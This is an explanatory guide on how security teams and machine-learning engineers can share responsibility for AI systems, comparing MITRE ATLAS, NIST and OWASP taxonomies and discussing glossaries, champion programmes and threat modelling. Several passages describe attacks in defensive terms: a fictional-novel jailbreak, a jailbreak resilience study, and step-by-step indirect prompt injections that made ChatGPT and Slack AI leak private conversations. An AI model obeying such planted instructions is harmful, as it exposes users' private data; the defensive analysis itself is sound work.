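*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for work on unintended failures and "security" for work on deliberate attacks. It illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental errors. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. The two problems look similar but need different tools, and usually different specialists.

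Under Lin and colleagues' rule, someone who invented the novel to get the recipe has carried out a security attack, and the security team should respond. A real novelist has found a safety failure, which the engineers should handle. But the chat log is the same in both cases, so whoever reads it has to guess the user's motive. Many users' motives fall somewhere between the two, like those of the people who taught Tay to be abusive for fun. The rule works better for the theft of a model's weights, because nobody steals them by accident.

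Khlaaf's report is older than both papers. The security company Trail of Bits published it in March 2023, although it appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. Khlaaf makes the same distinction as Qi and colleagues between harm by a system and harm to it, but uses it to argue that threat modelling is the wrong tool for measuring harms that the system causes, because it starts from an attacker and protects the system. The shop's threat model might well include the fake novelist, but it would probably leave out a customer who innocently asks how to clear a drain and gets advice that produces the same gas.

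Security teams' usual severity scores do not help much here either, since they rate individual vulnerabilities rather than the whole design. Khlaaf recommends a safety assessment that lists the hazards of a particular use of the model and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. The assessment can include a threat model, because an attack is one way for a hazard to cause harm. The shop would therefore treat the toxic-gas answer as a safety failure and bring in safety, security, engineering, policy and legal staff. Few shops have all of these staff, so the engineers would have to lead, with help from the security team.

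Khlaaf also warns that borrowed terms can give false assurance. A manager who reads that a chatbot has passed "red teaming" may imagine a staged attack on the whole organisation, when testers only probed the model for harmful answers. "Safe" can also mislead if engineers use it to mean that a system does what they intended. A self-driving car may move into the correct lane for a turn, as intended, but force another driver to brake hard. The weak point of Khlaaf's alternative is that the report leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a harm from an AI system, so the assessment still relies on judgement.

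Qi and colleagues give the best description of the case, but a simple test is more useful for deciding who goes first. Maple and colleagues tested eight language models by sending each one the same harmful requests twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. They call the difference the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap}=\text{share of acceptable answers to plain requests}-\text{share under attack}$$

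The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time even without an attack, and 18.65% of the time under attack. The exact rates are uncertain because the language models that judged the answers tended to mark safe ones as unsafe, and three of the eight models tested appeared safer under attack than without it.

The shop can do the same on a small scale, without guessing what the user wanted. It can send the plain request ten times, since a chatbot's answers vary. If the chatbot gives the recipe, the user did not need a jailbreak, and the engineers should start. If it refuses every time but answers the novelist, the security team should help find out what else gets through.

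### Agreeing on definitions or on the next action

The argument for settling definitions first is that a vague word can end up in forms and checklists, where nobody can explain it. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers have documented a response to every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and changes how the car detects objects. If the review form calls this an *anquan* problem, a word that covers both safety and security, the reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for a threat model. Zhao proposes a separate Chinese word, *anbao*, for security.

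Differing definitions can also leave gaps in law. Qi and colleagues describe academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include security, while lawmakers used to a narrower meaning leave it out. The US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

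The opposing argument is that people can cooperate without agreeing on definitions, and that some disagreements are about more than words. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security. Clearer terminology came ninth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. They warn against standardising terms too early and want people to record real disagreements instead of hiding them behind a definition.

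Companies that receive reports from the public already work largely by agreeing on what to do next. OpenAI (2026) has separate safety and security bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding problems. The two teams sort the reports and pass them to each other according to "scope and ownership". The toxic-gas recipe would earn nothing if a search engine could easily find it, but a jailbreak that defeats the company's biosafety test can earn $50,000 in a separate private programme. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty and asks people to report them inside the product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft considers how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available. The same report would go to different places at these companies, but each has told people where to send it.

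Both sides argue from examples, and neither has measured whether its approach prevents mistakes. For two teams in one organisation, it makes sense to start by agreeing on actions, because they can settle who handles a jailbreak in an hour but might argue for months about what "safety" means. Zhao's point still holds for words that appear in forms, release criteria or contracts, which are worth defining early.

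### A one-page glossary

1. One engineer and one security analyst write it together. A product manager or support lead then reads it, and the authors rewrite anything that person cannot follow.

2. Each author brings five real sentences from reports, tickets or emails that the other group misread. The words that caused the trouble go into the glossary, up to about ten. Everything else can wait.

3. Each entry gives both groups' meanings and a phrase to use instead. Adding the missing detail is often enough: "robust to misspelled input", "secure against someone with a customer account". Following one of Zhao's rules, the authors leave the official names of laws and standards as they are. They take the names of attacks from a published list.

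4. For "safety" and "security", the authors add three or four cases and write down who acts first in each. The entry for a jailbreak might say that the engineer on call sends the plain request ten times and contacts the security team the same day if the chatbot refuses every time.

5. If the authors can't agree on a word after one meeting, they work out what kind of disagreement it is. When each simply didn't know the other's usage, the entry lists both. When they disagree about something real, such as whether a crude recipe counts as a failure, they record both positions, and the person responsible for the model decides what to do in such cases.

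6. The incident form and the release checklist link to the page, which shows the date of its last review. The authors review it every six months, and whenever a report goes to the wrong team.

7. People are not using the glossary if reports keep bouncing between the teams, or if new documents still call a model "robust" without saying to what. The authors can also test it by giving one person from each group the same ten past cases and asking them separately which team should act first. With two teams to choose from, two people guessing at random would agree on about five, so a score of five or six means that the glossary isn't helping.

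## Choosing a published list of attacks and terms

A team writing a glossary does not have to invent names for attacks, because several organisations publish lists of them. The main candidates are MITRE's ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, and two top-ten lists from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software. All are free, and they overlap a good deal. But they were written for different readers, so a list that suits security teams may be hard for machine-learning engineers to follow, or the reverse.

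### ATLAS, for people who investigate attacks

Security analysts already had ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave. It is a table in which each column is a tactic, a goal an attacker has during an attack, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The entries in each column are techniques, the methods attackers use to achieve that goal.

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of October 2020 deliberately follows this layout. Microsoft, which helped make it, said the matrix was mainly for security analysts and did not want them to have to learn a new framework. Microsoft called the security of machine learning "an infosec problem". It had separate documents for engineers and developers, including a list of ways that models fail.

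The table of tactics also had room for all the steps of an attack, including those such as phishing that a list of attacks on models would leave out. Microsoft had found that attackers combine ordinary methods like phishing with attacks on the model, and that they steal a model to evade it later. A spammer with a private copy of a filter, for example, can test messages on it without sending any.

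MITRE developed the matrix into ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which has grown quickly. In 2021, ATLAS had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). By September 2025, it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). In August 2026, EC-Council, which certifies security staff, reported 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, five of them banks, for contributing, and report that MITRE now releases updates monthly.

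In the July release of MITRE ATLAS (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, so a security analyst will recognise most of them. The other two are getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model. A machine-learning engineer may need someone to explain that "lateral movement" means going from one compromised system to another.

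Two kinds of label are useful when both groups meet. Each technique has a maturity rating: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" if real attackers have used it. These ratings help when an analyst thinks attacks on models are futuristic. Most mitigations also carry a category label, such as "Technical - Cyber" for logging a model's inputs and outputs or "Technical - AI" for guardrails. These category labels are a reasonable first guess at which group should do the work.

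Some of the terms will confuse engineers. "Defense Evasion" in ATLAS means avoiding detection, not changing an input so that a model such as a spam filter misclassifies it. One case study uses the term for a prompt that an attacker hid on a web page by setting the font size to zero. "RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) Poisoning" means planting text among the documents that a language model searches before it answers. An engineer who hears that an assistant has been "poisoned" may check the training data and find nothing wrong. ATLAS also has two entries for obtaining a chatbot's hidden instructions, one rated feasible and the other demonstrated, so two analysts could easily file the same finding under different entries.

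The boundary with ATT&CK is also less clear than it was, because the October release added AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). An analyst may look in ATT&CK first.

### NIST's taxonomy, for describing an attacker precisely

NIST meant its terms for both the machine-learning and cybersecurity communities. Its taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

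The spammer who beat the invented filter would be classified as follows. The learning method is a classifier trained on labelled messages, and the stage of the attack is after deployment. The spammer's goal is to have spam accepted as ordinary mail. The spammer's capabilities are sending messages and seeing which ones arrive, and the spammer has no knowledge of the weights.

Engineers need this much detail because a defence that stops this spammer may fail against one who has stolen the model's weights. Research papers usually state which attacker they tested against, so an engineer can compare that attacker with the one that worries the security team.

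The 2025 edition added an index of attacks and mitigations. In a presentation, lead author Vassilev said its purposes included more precise references, software that checks compliance, and university teaching. With the index, teams can cite one attack in a ticket or contract instead of a chapter. The November 2026 draft by Vassilev and colleagues (SP 2400-102 E2026) keeps the same arrangement, and NIST points to a second index that covers attacks on agents.

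The draft calls AI "SI", short for Super Intelligence, and agents "agentic SI systems". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to use that name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The name doesn't limit the attacks to systems cleverer than people, but someone who searches the draft for "AI" could miss a lot.

Security and machine-learning teams that have just debated a glossary may well have comments on NIST's draft, which are due by 18 December 2026. Forms and contracts should cite the 2025 edition until the draft is final.

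### OWASP's lists, for people who build applications

OWASP has one list for language models and another for agents. The list for language models, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), came out on 3 August and is meant for developers, architects and security teams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* adds data scientists to the intended readers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents, which Vassilev helped to review.

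| Place | Language models (August 2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
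| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The first list is for a model used as a component of an application, and the second is for a model that acts, using tools and a memory. Many products now need both. Neither helps much with a spam filter or a credit model, because both lists cover only language models and the agents built from them.

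The 2026 ranking of language-model risks gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a security vendor, describes the data as 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare or if companies did not disclose injections into their own assistants, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

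By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom while it was near the top in the incident data, and it ended up seventh. Invicti describes the voters as people who attack and defend these systems every day, so they may not have seen a model's confident errors as their concern when no attacker caused them. An organisation that asks only its security team for priorities could underrate this risk too.

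Anyone who cites an entry by number should include the year, because number 7 was system prompt leakage in 2025 and is misinformation in 2026. An appendix matches the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST documents on AI risk. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is not among the nine, so a team that uses it with this list will have to match the two itself.

### One attack in all three

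A researcher made ChatGPT leak a user's conversation by planting instructions on a web page. MITRE ATLAS lists the attack in seven steps, each classified under a tactic.

1. **Resource development.** The researcher writes a prompt that tells ChatGPT to include an image in its answer and to put the user's conversation in the image's web address.
2. **Resource development.** The researcher places the prompt on a web page.
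3. **Initial access.** A user asks something that makes ChatGPT fetch the page, using a plugin called WebPilot.
4. **Execution.** ChatGPT follows the planted instructions and writes out the image address, conversation included.
5. **Exfiltration.** ChatGPT displays the image automatically. To do so it requests the address from the researcher's server, which receives the conversation as part of the request.
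6. **Privilege escalation.** The prompt can also make ChatGPT call a plugin the user did not ask for. In the demonstration this was Expedia's.
7. **Impact.** The user has lost private information and may face further attacks that make use of it.

An analyst can check each step for a way to stop the attack. Step 5 is probably the easiest to block. If the application refuses to load images from unknown servers, the conversation does not leak this way, even though the model obeyed the attacker. But the steps don't show how often the planted prompt works or whether different training would make the model ignore it, and an engineer would want to know both.

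NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. In its classification, the target is a generative model in use, the attacker's goal is to get private information, and the only capability required is control of a page that the model will read. The attacker needs no account and no knowledge of the weights. This description also fits a planted email or a shared document, so engineers can see from it that blocking one website will not help much. The classification doesn't mention the image, though, so someone relying on it alone might look for a fix in the model and overlook a fix in the display.

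In OWASP's list for language models, the same attack falls under four entries. The planted text is prompt injection, the leak is sensitive information disclosure, and the unrequested plugin call is excessive agency. The automatic image is improper output handling, which since this year explicitly includes programs that fetch whatever a model's output refers to. For an assistant that acts as an agent, the entry would be agent goal hijack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data. This split gives developers separate faults to work on, but it doesn't show the order of events. The ranking is also misleading here, since the easiest fix belongs to the entry ranked last.

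A similar attack on the workplace chat service Slack shows why it matters how the data gets out. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could post instructions in a public channel and get Slack's assistant to leak data from private channels the attacker could not see. Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, explains that the assistant showed the user a link, and clicking it sent the private data to the attacker's server. This attack has the same NIST class and the same first OWASP entry as the ChatGPT attack, but blocking images would not have stopped it. The difference would appear in ATLAS, at the exfiltration step.

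### Which list suits which conversation

| Question for the two groups | List to have open | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in this incident, and where could we have stopped it? | ATLAS | It puts the steps in order, in terms that analysts know |
| Would this defence stop the attacker we are worried about? | NIST | It separates what the attacker wants, knows and can do |
| What should we fix before the chatbot goes live? | OWASP, language models | Each entry is a fault with suggested fixes |
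| What may this agent do without asking? | OWASP, agents | It covers tools, permissions and memory |
| Could someone cheat the spam filter or the credit model? | NIST, then ATLAS | OWASP's two lists don't cover models of this kind |

An organisation that runs a chatbot and wants to start with a single list should probably choose OWASP's. It is meant for both developers and security teams, and two people can read through its ten entries in one meeting, which they couldn't do with the 170 techniques in ATLAS. The security team can look up the matching ATLAS techniques when it needs them. If the organisation mostly runs classifiers and forecasts, NIST's taxonomy is a better place to start.

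### How experts rank a standard taxonomy

Experts in the field do not seem to think a standard taxonomy is urgent. Gekker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND or the AI security company Irregular, published their agenda for AI security in July 2026. They interviewed senior people in AI development, cybersecurity and governance. Fourteen participants from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the possible priorities at a workshop, and seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. The researchers combined the results into a cost-effectiveness score, which weighs importance against the effort required and how much others are already doing.

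Clearer terminology came ninth on this score, and a resource hub came first. The hub would be a curated collection of tools, guidance and teaching material, with a "Start here" page for developers who are not security experts and links to existing work such as ATLAS. The agenda advises the hub's builders to make things easy to find, and treats a consistent taxonomy as helpful but optional. A company can copy the idea with little effort by making one internal page that links to the glossary, the chosen list and a few trusted tools, and shows when someone last checked each of them.

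The paper discloses several conflicts of interest. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, evaluations and audits, and two of them own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents. The disclosure lists recommendations that could bring these companies business, including specifications for red teaming, which came second for cost-effectiveness. The hub and the taxonomy aren't on that list, so there is less reason to suspect those two results. RAND also had reviewers with no financial interest check the paper for bias.

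A bigger problem is that only 14 people gave scores, so the gap between ninth place and sixth may be due to chance. They were also thinking about the whole field, especially the most advanced AI systems, whereas a bank with one chatbot may have more to gain from agreeing on terms.

### Does a shared list change what teams do?

No study appears to have compared teams that use one of these lists with similar teams that don't. In 2020 MITRE predicted that a common language would improve communication and collaboration across organisations, but it does not seem to have measured this since. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a consultancy's short assessment, reports that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". This professional experience deserves some weight, but the consultancy gives no figures, and teams can also treat a list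 of ten risks as a checkbox exercise.

The lists are popular. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of its new list in 48 hours. Downloads indicate interest, but they don't show what people did with the list afterward.

*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) gives the most concrete example of a list leading to something useful. MITRE's staff matched incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous supervision, to ATLAS techniques and worked out which techniques the attackers depended on. Defenders could then concentrate on blocking those. But MITRE's staff maintain ATLAS, and an ordinary security team might find the same work harder.

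Gekker and colleagues propose testing whether clearer definitions improve people's understanding. The improvement may be modest, since definitions and examples alone did not clear up the mistakes of Mink and colleagues' interviewees. Even a good result would not show whether anyone then acts differently. Security teams and machine-learning engineers will probably still need to talk through whichever list they choose.

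An organisation can at least check whether the list leads to changes in its own work. Whenever a review or an incident report cites an entry, someone can note beside it what changed as a result, such as a permission removed, a log added or a release delayed. If most of these notes are still blank after six months, people are citing the list without acting on it.

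## Deciding who is responsible for securing a model

The category labels in ATLAS help assign particular fixes, but someone still has to be responsible for the model as a whole. Most of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had no clear idea who that was. Several said they just followed their company's rules or protocols. Such people will probably do security work only if it is part of their job.

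### Four arrangements

The security team can take on models along with everything else it protects. This requires no new posts, and the team already has people on call and experience handling incidents. Kyle Gallatin, a machine-learning engineer at the job platform Handshake, estimated on the mnemonic security podcast episode *ML Engineers these days* that ordinary data and software security covers perhaps 95% of what a machine-learning application needs. But the security team can easily become a bottleneck. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires a security review before every launch, and its product teams grew faster than its number of reviewers. Gallatin also described projects that were delayed by two weeks because reviewers found, at the end, that the engineers had followed none of the rules. Gallatin admitted that the engineers hadn't told the security team any earlier.

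The main reason to make machine-learning engineers responsible for securing a model is that usually only they can change the model itself. AWS holds its product teams accountable for the security of what they build. The engineers need time and training for this work, and they may put a deadline ahead of it. Mink and colleagues cite research showing that software teams put other priorities ahead of security work unless someone had explicitly assigned it. Engineers who check their own model also have a reason to approve it, so AWS leaves the final review to a security engineer from outside the team.

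A security champion inside the machine-learning team is easy to add to either arrangement. The champion knows the model, hears about changes early and can translate between the groups. But a champion has another full-time job and often no authority to delay a release.

Hiring a specialist in both fields to work between the teams is the most expensive choice, judging by an estimate from Mink's interviewee in defence intelligence. Such people are also hard to find. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025), based on interviews with 19 experts at 12 companies, reports a shortage of skilled staff even for ordinary secure development. When a company does hire a specialist, everyone else may stop thinking about security, and the company loses the specialist's knowledge when that person leaves.

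A company can also move a security engineer into the machine-learning team. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) reports a suggestion to use mixed teams when developers won't take responsibility for security or when people are confused about who is responsible. The suggestion comes from a practitioners' webinar, not from a test.

For an organisation with a handful of models, it probably makes sense to start with roughly the arrangement AWS uses, in which the team that builds the model is responsible for securing it, a champion keeps in contact with the security team, and the security team does a final check before release. A specialist is easier to justify when outsiders can query a model trained on sensitive data, or when a wrong answer could injure someone.

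### Setting up a champion programme

AWS calls its champions Security Guardians. AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership* describes the program in enough detail to copy. Most of the steps below come from it, with some changes for machine learning.

1. Someone works out where security work is getting stuck. If reviews are slow because nobody in the company understands attacks on models, champions won't help until somebody has trained them.

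2. A senior manager backs the programme. AWS has found it hard to start one otherwise, and the champions' own managers have to give up some of their time.

3. The security team picks one or two teams for a pilot. AWS suggests a team that already cares about security, one that security reviews are holding up, or one with a high-risk product. A team whose model outsiders can query would be a good choice.

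4. An engineer volunteers and agrees the hours with their manager. Champions at AWS spend an average of 3.5 hours a month on questions and small tasks, plus about four hours on each review. With one review a month that comes to 90 hours a year, a little over two working weeks.

5. The champion and the security team write down what the champion does. At AWS, champions help with the threat model early on, and later check the team's design documents and automated test findings before the final review. In a machine-learning team they could also check where the training data came from. The champion needs training for every task on the list.

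6. The security team gives champions a reason to stay. AWS sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter about their champions' work and awards coloured belts, as in judo. OWASP (2025), which interviewed security leaders about their programmes, advises planning for staff changes, so each champion should have a deputy.

7. Someone measures whether anything has improved, for example how many security problems each team has and how long a release takes. The number of champions is easier to count but says little about this.

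### Evidence from ordinary software

Mink and colleagues recommend champions for machine learning because software companies have used them successfully, but they did not test the idea on machine-learning teams. The evidence from software is also fairly thin. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, found only 11 primary studies, from which it derived 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a programme.

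AWS reports the most impressive results. With champions, its security reviews had 22.5% fewer medium- and high-severity findings and took about 26.9% less time. AWS does not explain how it made the comparison. Its champions are volunteers, and it started with people its security engineers already knew were interested, so their teams may have been building safer products anyway. The time saving could also be smaller than it looks, because the champion spends four hours on each review. If the 26.9% refers to working hours and excludes the champion's, the programme saves time overall only on reviews that would otherwise have taken more than about 15 hours (4 ÷ 0.269).

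In *Security Champions Without Support*, Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023) followed the appointment of security champions in five development teams at a large e-commerce company. They scored each team's security practices with a standard OWASP questionnaire and held 15 interviews. Some teams adopted far more secure practices than others. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. All five teams had a champion, so the study had no comparison team without one. Still, it is a good reason to support champions after appointing them.

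Security champions who volunteer may do the job differently from those their manager picked. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, surveyed 73 champions at the Norwegian software company Visma and interviewed 11 people. Voluntary and assigned champions had different motives and tasks, and the company had trouble with training and communication. A report by the consultancy Forrester, *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks (But Probably Don’t)* (2026), found that 83% of effective programmes rely on volunteers. This figure would be more informative if the report also gave the share for ineffective programmes. Forrester also found that only 7% of organisations use dedicated tools to measure whether their programme reduces risk or changes behaviour, so it is hard to know which programmes are effective.

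The analogy also has a problem, which Mink and colleagues partly acknowledge. In earlier research, many software developers already knew about common vulnerabilities and how to fix them, whereas most of Mink's interviewees did not understand at least one of the basic ideas about attacks on models. A champion among web developers can often just remind colleagues to use a tool they already have, but a champion among machine-learning engineers may have to explain the attack and then admit that no good defence exists.

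Mink and colleagues therefore warn that champions may lack the expertise or resources to put defences in place, and recommend a specialist role as well. Where that costs too much, they suggest that someone on the security team learn more about machine learning, which would be enough for simpler fixes such as removing sensitive records from training data. They also cite studies in which relying on designated experts led other developers to treat security as somebody else's job. This could happen with a champion too. One precaution is to give every engineer a small duty, such as recording where their data came from, and have the champion check that it's done.

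### Data, packages and notebooks

Security teams and machine-learning engineers are likely to argue about what engineers may download and which data they may see long before anyone attacks a model. An engineer building a model tries many things quickly, often in a notebook, a document that runs code piece by piece and shows the results. Gallatin described a week with about five new code libraries and five downloaded models, and sometimes loaded the model files without checking them. Notebook code often never reaches the shared repository where automatic security scans run. Gallatin had also seen people leave a notebook open to the internet and learn only from a Google email that a stranger was using it to mine Bitcoin.

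Engineers also have good reason to want real customer data for these experiments, since invented data may not show how the model will perform. Security teams reasonably worry that this means an unusual number of people copying sensitive records into places nobody monitors.

Gordon Shotwell, a data scientist at Socure, which builds fraud models for banks, has negotiated this from the engineers' side. Shotwell's advice, as summarised by RStudio (2021), is that data scientists should explain what the data would be worth to the business, and the security team should explain exactly what it is afraid of. Suppose the engineers want sales orders to predict which customers will spend most, but the database also contains names, addresses and card numbers. Those explanations may show both sides that they can split the database and give the engineers only the orders.

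Shotwell also suggests that security staff write a small package through which everyone connects to a database. When the connection method has to change, they update the package and the engineers' code stays the same. For riskier work, engineers get a closed environment without internet access that contains a read-only copy of the data and an offline stock of packages. Engineers who lack a package they need will look for a way round the restriction, and probably won't find a safe one, so someone has to answer requests for new packages within a day or so.

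This is one practitioner's experience. RStudio published it and sold a product for supplying packages offline, so the advice to buy security tools instead of building them deserves some suspicion. The closed environment has independent support, since the UK and European documents described below both require separate environments for development. A closed environment would have prevented the Bitcoin mining, but it does not stop a customer from attacking the finished model through ordinary queries.

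Gallatin advises security teams to train a model themselves, using whatever beginner's guide the company gives its engineers. An analyst who has spent an afternoon doing this will know which restrictions make the work impossible.

### What official guidance assigns

The US cyber security agency, CISA, and its British counterpart, the NCSC, wrote *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 23 organisations backed (CISA, 2023). The guidelines make the provider of an AI component responsible for the security of the customers who use it, because customers usually can't see enough to judge the risks. Where a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell customers about it and advise them how to use the component safely. Inside an organisation, data scientists and developers should keep up with threats and help "risk owners" make informed decisions. This leaves the decisions to someone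 other than the engineers, but the guidelines don't specify who.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the work in more detail. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators run it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians control the data and permission to use them. For example, developers must record where public training data came from, and data custodians must make sure the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its data. Operators must test the system before deployment, with the developers' support.

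These roles mostly describe organisations in a supply chain, not teams in one company. A company that builds and runs its own model is both developer and operator, and has to divide the duties itself. The Code doesn't assign any duties to a security team as such. It requires operators to log what users and the system do ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"), so a company could meet the requirement without anyone reading them.

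ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turns the Code into a European standard and keeps that gap. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its roles are almost the same as the Code's, but system operators now also include whoever maintains the system. ETSI adds that developers can count as "providers" under the EU's AI Act and operators as "deployers", and that an operator who changes a system can become a provider. A security team should therefore ask the company's lawyers before engineers modify a model they bought.

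### One model, from design to deletion

A hypothetical bank trains a credit model on its customers' records and lets business clients query the model. Under the Code, the bank is the developer, the operator and the data custodian. The table follows the Code's five stages but divides the work among people.

| Stage | Who decides | Who does the work | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Head of lending: whether to build the model and which risks to accept | The lead engineer and a security analyst list likely attacks; the data manager identifies sensitive records | Legal staff |
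| Development | Data manager: which records the model may learn from | Engineers record the source and date of each dataset; the security team sets up a closed environment | Head of lending, if leaving out records reduces accuracy |
| Deployment | Head of lending: whether to release | Engineers test what the answers reveal; an outside tester attacks the model; the security team limits each client's queries | Clients and support staff |
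| Maintenance | Security analyst on call: whether to suspend access. Head of lending: when to restore it | A named engineer and a named analyst read the query log together every week; engineers retrain the model | Data manager, and clients whom a change affects |
| End of life | Head of lending: when to retire the model | Engineers delete the model, its settings and copies of the data; the data manager checks; the security team closes accounts | Clients |

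The head of lending makes most of the decisions because the lending department loses money both when the model is inaccurate and when it leaks. An engineer would tend to favour accuracy and a security analyst the defence. But the head of lending may accept a risk that falls mainly on customers, so the security team needs a way to take an objection to someone more senior.

Suppose the weekly log shows that one client has sent 2,000 queries about people who never applied to that client for a loan. The analyst notices the volume, and the engineer recognises an attempt to find out whose records the model was trained on. The analyst on call suspends the account and tells the data manager. The engineers estimate how much accuracy the model would lose if they trained it to reveal less, and the head of lending decides whether to accept the lower accuracy.

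### Signs that nobody is responsible

A completed table can still describe a company where nobody does the work. Some signs are easy to check:

- Nobody can name the person responsible, or that person has no hours for the job.
- The log exists, but nobody can remember when they last read it.
- The same weakness has been on the list for several releases, and each group thinks the other is working on it.
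- Engineers use personal accounts or laptops because nobody answers requests for data or packages.
- The champion changed jobs months ago and is still on the contact list.
- Nobody knows who could switch the model off tonight, or the only person who could is on holiday.

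## Holding a joint threat-modelling session

Once an organisation has decided who is responsible for a model, those people have to agree on what could happen to it. They can do this in a threat-modelling session, a meeting that produces a written account of who might attack the system and how. Security teams have held such meetings about ordinary software for years, but when the system is a model, the machine-learning engineers need to attend too.

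A first session on one model should fit into two hours. Messas (2024), in *sAIfe*, had two researchers try a simple method on a system they chose, which took about an hour. But both were computer scientists, so neither had to explain their profession to the other.

### The meeting, step by step

The group needs an engineer who trains the model, someone who prepares its data, a security analyst, and the person who decides which risks to accept. The person who decides on risks can save the group a lot of time. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. Its advisers would check every letter, so the firm worried less about bad drafts than about leaked customer data. This cut the list of things to examine from ten to four.

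1. An engineer draws the pipeline, from the original sources of the data to the monitoring of the running model (30 minutes). Engineers usually do this well, and Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees drew whole workflows. But they may leave out the tools they work with, so the analyst should ask about notebooks, storage and dashboards, and whether each one needs a login. MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments, doesn't require one by default, according to the chip maker NVIDIA.

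2. The group marks who can read and who can write at each point (20 minutes). Engineers know who can open the training set, but the analyst should ask who could have changed the data before they arrived. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI. About 72% said that outsiders could not access their training data, but at least 42% of those people took some of it from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that someone else had trained, which is another way for outsiders to write to the system. The group should also note how many queries an outsider can send. Most respondents who allowed any queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

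3. The security team names possible attackers and what each one wants (15 minutes). Both groups tend to think of intruders first. The engineers and the decision-maker can add people who have permission to be there, such as customers, data suppliers and the workers who label data.

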